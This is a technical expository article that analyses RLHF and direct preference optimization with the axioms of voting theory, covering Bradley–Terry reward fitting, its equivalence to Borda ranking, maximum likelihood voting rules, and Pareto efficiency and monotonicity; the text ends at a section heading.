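# RLHF and direct preference optimization judged by the axioms of voting theory

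## How preference training turns many judgments into one ranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each response a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

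Annotators often disagree, yet RLHF and direct preference optimization each produce a single model for everyone. They resemble elections, where a voting rule turns many ballots into one result. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, which it evaluates using axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. One axiom is that a rule must never rank b above a when every voter prefers a. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have applied these axioms to the objectives used to train language models.

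Each annotator is a voter and each response is a candidate. The profile is all the annotators' preferences over the responses, and an aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a profile, or comparisons drawn from it, into one ranking, reward function or policy. The annotator need not be a person. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle, such as "prefer the less toxic response", as a voter.

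### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a pipeline that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI trained a second network on these comparisons to give each response a reward. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses earned more reward.

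The link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It states that response a beats response b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins the comparison 50% of the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo documented the model in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry, after whom it is named, independently rediscovered it in 1952. Replacing σ with another increasing function F gives the wider family of random utility models.

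To fit the rewards, developers choose the ones that make the observed comparisons most probable, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term for each comparison. A term equals 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the winner's lead grows, and it rises almost in a straight line when the reward puts the loser far ahead. Any rule that picks the reward by minimizing a sum of such penalties is a loss-based rule.

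### From a reward to a policy

A language model answers at random. For each prompt x it assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x), and this assignment is its policy. The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

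This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, divide the objective by −β, which turns it into the task of minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That average equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π\*. A small β therefore lets small differences in reward move a great deal of probability. (Notation varies: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

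Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss. With w for the winning response and l for the losing one, it is

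L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)] ).

Developers can minimize this loss directly over policies, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They also proved that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, every reward function has this form, up to a constant for each prompt. In the ideal case of a fully flexible policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF therefore reach the same optimum from the same comparisons, and theorems about the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit also hold for DPO's implicit reward.

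### Why fitting a reward is a kind of voting

The Bradley–Terry model uses a single reward function. If 60 annotators prefer a and 40 prefer b, the model treats the 40 as random deviations from a common scale on which a scores slightly higher. This is reasonable if the annotators are all estimating the same thing and disagree because some are tired or careless, but it describes them poorly if they want different things.

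Early practitioners knew that the common scale was doubtful. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their comparison questions had no unambiguous right answer. The InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that annotators disagreed substantially on about 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. In samples of these disagreements, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the data favored one response about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when training used every individual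 label.

Pooled comparisons don't show whether people are inconsistent or disagree with each other. If everyone chose a over b six times in ten, the data would be the same as if 60% always chose a and 40% always chose b. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the judgments but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. Its example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs that information.

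Suppose the split is 80 to 20 between a response that omits the grant and one that mentions it. The Bradley–Terry fit then sets the reward for omitting it log(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than the reward for mentioning it. The formula for π\* multiplies the reference policy's odds of omitting it by (80/20)^(1/β). With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the trained model mentions the grant 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, the odds against mentioning it are about a million to one. One ranking can't satisfy both sides, and the loss function favors the majority. The comparisons don't record how much the grant matters to the students who need it.

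### What an axiom is

An estimation method can be judged by how close it comes to the truth. If annotators really disagree, there may be no such truth, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the axiomatic approach then fits better. An axiom is a condition on how a rule's output must relate to its input, for every profile or for every profile of a stated kind, so one counterexample shows that a rule fails it. Axioms about rankings can be applied to a reward function by ordering the responses from highest reward to lowest.

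Six axioms recur in the work on preference training:

- Pareto efficiency: if every annotator prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b.
- Monotonicity: if a gains support and nothing else changes, a does not fall.
- Majority consistency, in its pairwise form (PMC): if the majority preferences on all pairs form one ranking, the rule returns that ranking.
- Independence of clones: adding a near-copy of a response does not change how the rule treats the others.
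- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of a and b depends only on how annotators compare a with b.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which annotator holds which preferences.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into one complete and consistent ranking while satisfying both Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a dictatorship, one voter's ranking always prevails. The usual response is to weaken the independence condition, which leaves many rules to choose from.

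*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of voting rule matters with an example of 23 voters, in which three respectable rules pick three different winners. Four voters rank the candidates A, B, C from best to worst; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives the order C, B, A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which sets aside the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, gives B, C, A.

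### The Bradley–Terry fit ranks by Borda score

In an idealized setting, preference training provably ranks responses as one of these rules, the Borda count, does. The setting has one prompt and a finite set of m responses. For every pair, the share P(a ≻ b) of annotators who prefer a to b is known. The reward is unrestricted, so each response can receive any score regardless of the others' scores. A response's Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to the responses it is compared with. Under these assumptions, the Bradley–Terry optimum puts a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda score.

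The proof is short. With every pair counting equally, the loss is

L(r) = − Σ P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs.

Its derivative with respect to r(a) is the sum, over every other response b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b). At the minimum this is zero, so

Σ P(a ≻ b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all b other than a.

The left side is m − 1 times the Borda score of a, and the right side is the model's prediction of the same total. Adding ½ to both sides, which equals σ(0), the comparison of a with itself, turns the right side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all m responses b. The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. Therefore, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

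The argument works only if the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, if every annotator prefers a to everything else, the loss keeps falling as r(a) grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee a minimum by adding a small penalty on squared rewards. This preserves the ordering because it only adds another increasing term to f. If some responses are compared more often than others, the Borda score becomes an average weighted by those frequencies.

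Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between predicted and actual wins to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech later rediscovered or restated it. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the theorem in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

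Solving the equations for the profile of 23 voters gives the rewards below, with A's reward set to zero. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula for π\* to a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third.

| Response | Borda score | Reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20/46 ≈ 0.43 | 0 | 28% | 3% |
| B | 24/46 ≈ 0.52 | 0.23 | 35% | 35% |
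| C | 25/46 ≈ 0.54 | 0.29 | 37% | 62% |

The fit puts C above B although 13 of the 23 annotators prefer B to C. Any ranking would contradict at least one majority here, because the majorities form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). C's lead over B also depends on how annotators rank A, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the four annotators who rank C, A, B moved A to the bottom, B would gain four points and overtake C, though nobody had changed their mind about B and C.

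### Two differences from an election

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voters can rank all of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that annotators see only a sample from an endless space of prompts and responses, and each judges a small part of that sample. The reward must still score responses nobody has compared, which a table of independent scores cannot do. Developers therefore use a restricted reward class, in which one function with shared parameters computes every reward, so raising one response's score shifts the scores of others. The Borda theorem does not cover this case, and its guarantees can fail. For example, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the text, a response that every annotator prefers to another can still be ranked below it.

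The other difference is that an election produces a winner or a ranking, whereas developers deploy a policy, which samples its answers from a probability distribution. Training raises the ratio π\*/π_ref most for the response with the highest reward, but the probabilities themselves can rank the responses differently from the rewards. Suppose the reference policy in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. At β = 0.1 the trained model answers B about 74% of the time and C about 22%, although C has the higher reward. An axiom that holds for the reward may therefore fail for the policy, which needs its own axioms. Social choice theory offers some, because it has a large literature on rules whose outcome is a probability distribution, as Conitzer and colleagues note.

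## Voting rules as estimates of a hidden truth

Choosing the rewards that make the comparisons most probable is called maximum likelihood estimation, and its justification is much older than Arrow's theorem. In a 1785 essay, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, assumed that one ranking of the candidates is correct and that each vote is a noisy report of it. On this view, the best voting rule returns the ranking that is most likely given the votes.

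### Condorcet's noise model

In Condorcet's model, a voter who compares two candidates picks the better one with probability p, which is above 1/2 and the same for every voter and pair. Errors are independent. With two candidates, the majority's choice is the most likely answer, and it becomes more reliable as the electorate grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 voters about 99.9% of the time.

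With more candidates, take any proposed ranking and count how many of the voters' pairwise judgments agree with it. If k out of N judgments agree, the votes have probability p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k) under that ranking. Since p is greater than 1 − p, more agreement always means a higher likelihood, so the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most judgments. John Kemeny proposed this rule in 1959, and it bears his name. Condorcet had solved only the cases of two and three candidates. Young (2013), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, an article first printed in 1988, connected Condorcet's method for finding the most likely ranking with Kemeny's rule. (Independent errors can make a single voter's judgments circular. The usual repair, the Mallows model, allows only votes that form a ranking and rescales their probabilities, which doesn't change which ranking is most likely.)

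In the earlier example, three voting rules picked three different winners from the same 23 voters. Those voters make 69 pairwise judgments. Twelve voters put A above B, 13 put B above C and 15 put C above A. The last two columns of the table below show how probable each ranking is after the vote, assuming all six rankings were equally probable beforehand.

| Ranking | Judgments that agree | Probability at p = 0.6 | Probability at p = 0.52 |
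|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 39 | 52% | 23% |
| C, A, B | 37 | 23% | 20% |
| C, B, A | 36 | 15% | 18% |
| A, B, C | 33 | 5% | 14% |
| B, A, C | 32 | 3% | 13% |
| A, C, B | 30 | 1% | 11% |

Kemeny's rule returns B, C, A for any p, but the most likely ranking need not begin with the candidate most likely to be best. A candidate's chance of being best is the total probability of the two rankings that start with it. At p = 0.6, that chance is 55% for B and 39% for C, but at p = 0.52 C leads by 38% to 36%.

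C is also the Borda winner, as expected when votes are very noisy. A ranking's probability is then almost a linear function of the number of judgments that agree with it, so a candidate's chance of being the best depends on the average number of agreeing judgments for the two rankings it heads. This average is 36.5 for C, 35.5 for B and 31.5 for A, which is each candidate's Borda points (25, 24 and 20) plus 11.5. Young points out that, contrary to Condorcet's claim, a candidate who beats every other by a majority is not always the most likely to be the best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate.

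### Which voting rules are estimators

Different noise models lead to different rules, so a defender of almost any rule might hope to find a noise model that justifies it. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, a paper dating from 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) examined which common rules have such a model. They required the votes to be independent given the truth and identically distributed. Without independence, every rule would have one, because the model could give zero probability to every set of votes on which the rule would get the answer wrong.

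Every scoring rule, which awards points for each position on a ballot, picks the candidate most likely to be the best under some noise model. To prove this, suppose w is truly the best candidate, and let the probability of a vote be proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives w. Under Borda with three candidates, a ballot with w first is then twice as likely as one with w second and four times as likely as one with w last. Multiplying over all voters gives a probability proportional to 2 raised to w's total score, so the candidate with the highest score is the most likely to be the best.

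| Rule | Can estimate the best candidate | Can estimate the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules (plurality, Borda, veto) | yes | yes |
| Instant runoff | no | yes, if the number of votes is bounded |
| Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs, Bucklin | no | no |

Copeland's rule scores each candidate by the number of majority contests it wins minus the number it loses, and maximin ranks each candidate by its worst contest. Bucklin's rule ranks each candidate by how far down the ballots one must go before more than half the voters have included it.

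The negative results rest on an argument about merging two groups of voters. Suppose a rule gives the same answer s for each group. If the rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, no other answer makes either group's votes more probable than s does. Because votes are independent, the probability of all the votes together is the product of the two groups' probabilities, so no other answer makes the merged votes more probable either. A rule that switches to a different answer when the groups merge is therefore not a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model with independent votes.

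Under instant runoff, a candidate can win two districts separately but lose when their votes are combined. In one district of 13 voters, six rank the candidates b, a, c, four rank them a, b, c and three rank them c, a, b. Candidate c is eliminated first, and a then beats b by 7 to 6. A second district has the same votes with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. Together, the districts give nine first places to b, nine to c and only eight to a, so a is eliminated first. The example doesn't rule out a noise model for whole rankings, because the districts produce different rankings (a, b, c and a, c, b). Conitzer and Sandholm construct such a model, using probabilities of very different sizes.

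*Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia) later showed that no fixed set of probabilities works for instant runoff when the number of voters is unlimited. It also showed that a rule that treats all candidates alike is a maximum likelihood estimator of the ranking exactly when each vote gives points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. The points come from taking the logarithm of a product of probabilities. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) extended the equivalence to other kinds of ballots and outcomes, subject to a balance condition on the points.

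Judging voting rules by axioms can conflict with judging them as estimates of a hidden truth. Copeland and ranked pairs always elect a candidate who beats every other by a majority, if one exists, but neither is a maximum likelihood estimator of the truth under any model of independent, identically distributed errors. Borda can fail to elect such a candidate, yet it is a maximum likelihood estimator under several noise models.

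### From rankings to utilities

In Condorcet's model, a voter is as likely to confuse the best candidate with the worst as to confuse two near-equals. The model also allows circular judgments, and finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of candidates. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) describes a move in the literature to random utility models, a family of models from economics that avoids the first two problems. In these models, each candidate has a true utility, and a voter perceives each utility with random noise and ranks the candidates accordingly. Voters often swap candidates with similar utilities but rarely swap those far apart, and no individual vote can be circular because each voter is ordering real numbers.

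The shape of the noise determines the model. Louis Thurstone's version uses normally distributed noise and is called the Thurstone–Mosteller model when applied to pairwise comparisons. If the noise on each utility has variance 1/2, a beats b with probability Φ(r(a) − r(b)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale has a logistic distribution, so for a single pair Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry. A utility lead of 1 wins 84% of comparisons under Thurstone–Mosteller and 73% under Bradley–Terry, but the units of utility differ between the two models.

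Plackett–Luce is popular largely because it has a simple formula for the probability of a ranking, which Thurstone's model lacks. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the likelihood is concave for both kinds of noise, so a search for the best utilities can't get stuck on a local peak, and they gave a sampling method for fitting the normal version. On a dataset of election ballots and another of sushi rankings, normal noise fitted better than Plackett–Luce given a reasonable amount of data. The logistic curve in reward modeling is a convenient choice, and showing that it describes how people err would require other evidence.

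Annotators also compare only some of the candidates. Xia and Conitzer's *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders* extends the likelihood approach to such incomplete votes by treating the result for each pair as independent. The resulting class of rules generalizes both Kemeny and Borda.

### What each standard assumes

The case for maximum likelihood depends on four premises:

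- One ranking, or one set of utilities, is correct regardless of what the voters prefer.
- Votes depend on that truth through a noise model whose form is known.
- Voters' errors are independent.
- The errors follow the same distribution for every voter.

The axiomatic case does not depend on the first premise, which Ge and colleagues reject for alignment. Even if there is no correct ranking to recover, we can still judge a rule by how its output responds to the votes. Because nobody knows the votes in advance, that response should be acceptable for every profile.

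Agreement rates can't show which account is right. If two annotators are each right with probability p, independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors could therefore mean that each was right about 84% of the time, or that none erred and their tastes differed.

Even when there is a truth, the other premises can fail. Annotators who share a bias towards longer answers make the same mistake, so hiring more of them doesn't remove it. If some annotators are more reliable than others, maximum likelihood weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. In Condorcet's model, one voter who is right 90% of the time counts for more than five who are right 60% of the time. This weighting is sensible for measuring something, but it violates anonymity, the axiom that all voters count alike.

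### Pooling two populations

The case for estimation is strongest when one person makes repeated, slightly inconsistent judgments. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia note that developers usually pool many people's comparisons to improve accuracy, which they call a "leap of faith" because it undercuts the reasoning behind the noise model.

Suppose 60% of the comparisons come from people for whom responses a, b and c have rewards 3, 0 and −3, and 40% come from people for whom the rewards are −3, 0 and 3. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but no Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled data, in which a beats b 59% of the time, b beats c 59% of the time and a beats c 60% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, so the first two rates would imply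 that a beats c about 68% of the time.

If every pair appears equally often, the best single fit gives a, b and c rewards of about 0.26, 0 and −0.26. The fitted gap between neighboring responses is therefore about 0.26, whereas the actual gap in both groups is 3. More data would make the estimates more precise but no closer to anyone's actual rewards. They mostly reflect the 60:40 mix, and if the developer recruited 40% from the first group and 60% from the second, the signs of the rewards for a and c would reverse. The likelihood of the pooled data is still well defined, but its maximum no longer estimates a truth that the annotators share.

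Noothigattu and colleagues describe two real systems that handled this differently. For a project on kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney. They fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers and used the ranking to help an algorithm prioritize patients. For a food rescue charity, Lee and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each stakeholder's comparisons of possible recipients, then combined the models' predictions with the Borda count. The second design suits the premises better because it uses estimation to smooth out each person's inconsistency and voting to settle disagreements between people. But it needs enough comparisons from each person to fit a separate model, while the pooled design does not.

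### Testing estimators against axioms

A voting rule can also be designed as a statistical estimate and then checked against the axioms. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) does this for two rules that choose the candidate most likely to be the best. One rule assumes the Mallows model, and the other allows the true comparisons between candidates to contain cycles, which makes the winner easy to compute. Both rules satisfy anonymity and monotonicity and treat all candidates alike, but both can reject a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first.

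A version of their counterexample works with eleven voters. Six rank the candidates a, b, c and five rank them b, c, a. A majority puts a first, but in the Mallows model with p = 0.55, b has a 54% chance of being the best and a only 40%. All eleven voters place b above c, so the ranking a, c, b is very improbable, and a can realistically be the best only if the true ranking is a, b, c. Candidate b is the best under two plausible rankings, b, a, c and b, c, a. If the voters are trying to identify, say, the best medical treatment, and each is barely better than chance, b is the correct choice and following the majority would reduce accuracy. If the six simply want a, that calculation is irrelevant, though one can still argue for b on the ground that nobody ranks it last.

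The assumed error rate decides whether the conflict arises. Xia, in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, found the exact boundary for the rule based on the Mallows model. With φ = (1 − p)/p and m candidates, the rule always elects a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats each other one by a majority, if and only if

φ + φ² + … + φ^(m−1) ≤ 1.

For three candidates, this requires p to be at least about 0.62, and p of 2/3 or more is enough for any number of candidates. When some candidates tie majority contests but lose none, the strict Condorcet criterion requires the rule to return exactly those candidates. Xia also proved that no rule that minimizes expected loss in this framework can always meet this criterion, whatever the noise model or loss function.

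Xia designed other estimators that satisfy the ordinary criterion and are quick to compute. One still uses the model that allows cycles, but penalizes a choice by the number of candidates truly better than it. With m candidates, it always elects a Condorcet winner when p is at least (m − 1)/m, which is 2/3 for three candidates and 9/10 for ten. Its winners are always among those of a version of Copeland's rule as p approaches 1, and among those of Borda's rule as p approaches 1/2.

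When the votes come from a single ranking with Mallows noise, much of this conflict disappears with enough data. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that, in this case, the probability that Kemeny's rule and both of their estimators choose the truly best candidate approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The axioms matter more when there are few voters or the noise model is wrong, and there is good reason to suspect the model when annotations are pooled. These results apply to complete rankings, but reward models learn from pairwise comparisons through a random utility model, so Noothigattu and colleagues had to analyze the axioms separately for that setting.

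## Pareto efficiency, monotonicity and separability with unrestricted rewards

The kidney and food projects described earlier led Noothigattu and colleagues to ask in 2020 which axioms a ranking fitted to people's comparisons satisfies. They proved that, for unrestricted rewards, the maximum likelihood fit satisfies a version of Pareto efficiency and a strong form of monotonicity. It fails separability, and it can contradict the majority preferences between pairs of alternatives even when those preferences are consistent with one another.

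In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), 289 people compared all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, which differed in age (30 or 70), drinking and history of skin cancer. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem won 94% of comparisons. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept, and the fitted scores only broke ties between allocations with equally many transplants. In simulations, the order of the profiles substantially changed the chances of patients with hard-to-match blood types, while the exact scores made little further difference. For the food charity, good axiomatic properties could justify replacing the separate models with a pooled one.

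### When the estimate exists

The axioms apply to the fitted rewards, but a best fit doesn't always exist. The comparison graph has an arrow from x to y whenever x beat y at least once, and it is strongly connected if one can follow arrows from any response to any other. The Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit, unique up to adding a constant to every reward, exactly when this graph is strongly connected. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) attributes the theorem to Ford (1957), and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Zermelo (1929).

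The condition is necessary because, if a group of responses has beaten some outsiders and never lost to one, raising every reward in the group by 1 makes those wins more probable and leaves the probabilities of all other results unchanged. No finite rewards can then fit best. Conversely, if the graph is strongly connected, very spread-out rewards leave a wide gap somewhere in the order, and some response below the gap must have beaten one above it. That result would be so improbable that equal rewards would fit better.

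One annotator's ranking of several responses never meets the condition, because the top response never loses a comparison. Fitting finite rewards to such a ranking therefore requires the penalty on squared rewards.

### Pareto efficiency

In an election, Pareto efficiency applies when every voter ranks a above b. Pooled comparisons may not show who preferred what, so the axiom needs a new definition. An obvious candidate requires a's reward to be at least as high as b's whenever a has beaten b and b has never beaten a.

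Noothigattu and colleagues reject this definition because of a three-response dataset in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The definition would require r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c) ≥ r(a), so all three rewards would have to be equal, despite a's 100 wins over b. In the Bradley–Terry fit, r(a) is instead 2.34 above r(c), and r(c) is 2.34 above r(b), which contradicts both of the single comparisons.

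Their repaired axiom requires r(a) ≥ r(b) when three conditions hold:

- a beats b more often than b beats a.
- For every other response x, a beats x more often than b does.
- Every such x beats a less often than it beats b.

The maximum likelihood fit satisfies this axiom for any strictly increasing F. To prove it, suppose the best fit puts a below b, and swap their two rewards. Consider the wins over some other response x. Before the swap, the log-likelihood contains

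n(a ≻ x) · log F(r(a) − r(x)) + n(b ≻ x) · log F(r(b) − r(x)),

where n counts comparisons. The larger count, n(a ≻ x), multiplies the smaller logarithm. The swap pairs the larger count with the larger logarithm, which increases the sum. The same reasoning applies to x's wins over a and b, and to the comparisons between a and b. All other terms stay the same, so the swapped rewards fit better, which contradicts the assumption that the original fit was the best.

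For example, suppose a wins 8 of 10 comparisons with x, b wins 6 of 10 with x, and a wins 6 of 10 against b. Suppose also that a Bradley–Terry fit assigns r(a) = 0, r(b) = 1 and r(x) = 0. Swapping the rewards of a and b raises the log-likelihood by 0.76 for their wins over x, 1.24 for their losses to x and 2.00 for the comparisons between a and b. The total gain of 4.00 makes the data about 55 times more probable.

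The proof also covers unanimity among annotators who rank every response. If they all put a above b, then anyone who puts b above x must also put a above x. a and b may now have equal counts against x, but the direct comparisons between a and b still make the swap a strict improvement. The proof still holds with a penalty on squared rewards, because swapping two rewards leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

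When annotators compare some pairs more often than others, the axiom can fail to apply even where the answer seems obvious. A conference reviewer of Noothigattu and colleagues gave an example in which a usually beats b and wins 99 of 100 comparisons with x, while b wins only 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons with x. The second condition fails because 10,000 is more than 99, though a has clearly done better. The reviewer suggested using differences or ratios instead.

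The swap also requires that a and b can exchange rewards without changing any other reward. This is always possible with unrestricted rewards but usually not in a restricted class. Pareto efficiency can fail in such a class, as Ge and colleagues proved for linear rewards.

### Monotonicity

If annotators add comparisons in which a beats b, a should not suffer and b should not benefit. The strong form of monotonicity requires this relative to every response. Let r be the fitted rewards before the addition and r′ the rewards after it. Then, for every response x,

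r′(a) − r′(x) ≥ r(a) − r(x) and r′(b) − r′(x) ≤ r(b) − r(x).

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the maximum likelihood fit satisfies this when F is strictly increasing, differentiable and log-concave (the graph of log F never curves upward). The logistic and normal curves both meet these conditions.

The proof for three responses starts by fixing a's reward at zero. Adding wins of a over b then cannot raise b's reward. If it did, the old rewards would fit the new data better than the new rewards do, because they were already the best fit for the old comparisons and would give the added wins a higher probability.

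Let ψ(r(b)) be the best reward for c given b's reward. Adding the new comparisons doesn't change ψ, because they don't involve c. Log-concavity makes ψ increasing, so when b's reward falls, c's cannot rise. Response a therefore keeps or extends its lead over both. Repeating the argument with b's reward fixed gives the other half of the axiom.

ψ increases because the comparisons between b and c act like a force on c's reward. Under Bradley–Terry, the upward force equals c's actual wins over b minus its predicted wins. If b's reward falls, c's predicted wins rise, so the force weakens and c's reward settles lower. For any log-concave F, the upward force likewise never strengthens as c's lead over b grows.

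Monotonicity can fail when F is not log-concave. Suppose a and c have beaten each other ten times each, b has beaten c five times and a once, and a has beaten b 100 times. If F is the Cauchy distribution, the best fit puts a about 0.11 above c. If a's wins over b increase to 200, the lead shrinks to about 0.06, which violates monotonicity. The five losses to b lower c's score, but they count less as b falls further behind, because the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails make large upsets fairly common. With the same change in the data, a's lead over c in the Bradley–Terry fit grows from 0.94 to 1.00.

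With more than three responses, the proof treats all the responses assumed to have gained on a as a group. Returning that group to its old position relative to a would improve the new fit, again because of log-concavity, so the group must be empty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that other responses keep their order. In one simulation with four responses, adding wins for b over c reversed the order of a and d.

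*Winner monotonicity* is weaker. As Ge and colleagues define it, if a rule ranks a first and an annotator then moves a up, a must stay first. It applies only to the top response and doesn't limit how far a's lead may shrink. The strong form implies it for the unrestricted fit, because moving a up past b removes a win for b and adds a win for a, and neither change can reduce a's lead over any other response.

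Monotonicity can fail when rewards share parameters. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example with rewards that are linear in two features. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1), so b's reward is always twice a's, and a can rank above b only if both rewards are negative. If all the rewards start at zero, a win for a over b makes a's reward negative and leaves c's at zero, so a falls below c. Fageot and colleagues proved that the fit is monotone when each response has an independent score and the squares of the scores are penalized, even if annotators also report how strongly they prefer one response. They found that some linear models are also monotone, including one that adds a score for a response's category to a score for the response itself.

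Language models share parameters in far more complicated ways. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models on preference data and found that a training step sometimes lowered the score of the response the annotator had chosen. For DPO and similar losses, they proved a weaker guarantee. At a well-behaved minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight does not shrink the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, though both scores may fall.

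### Separability

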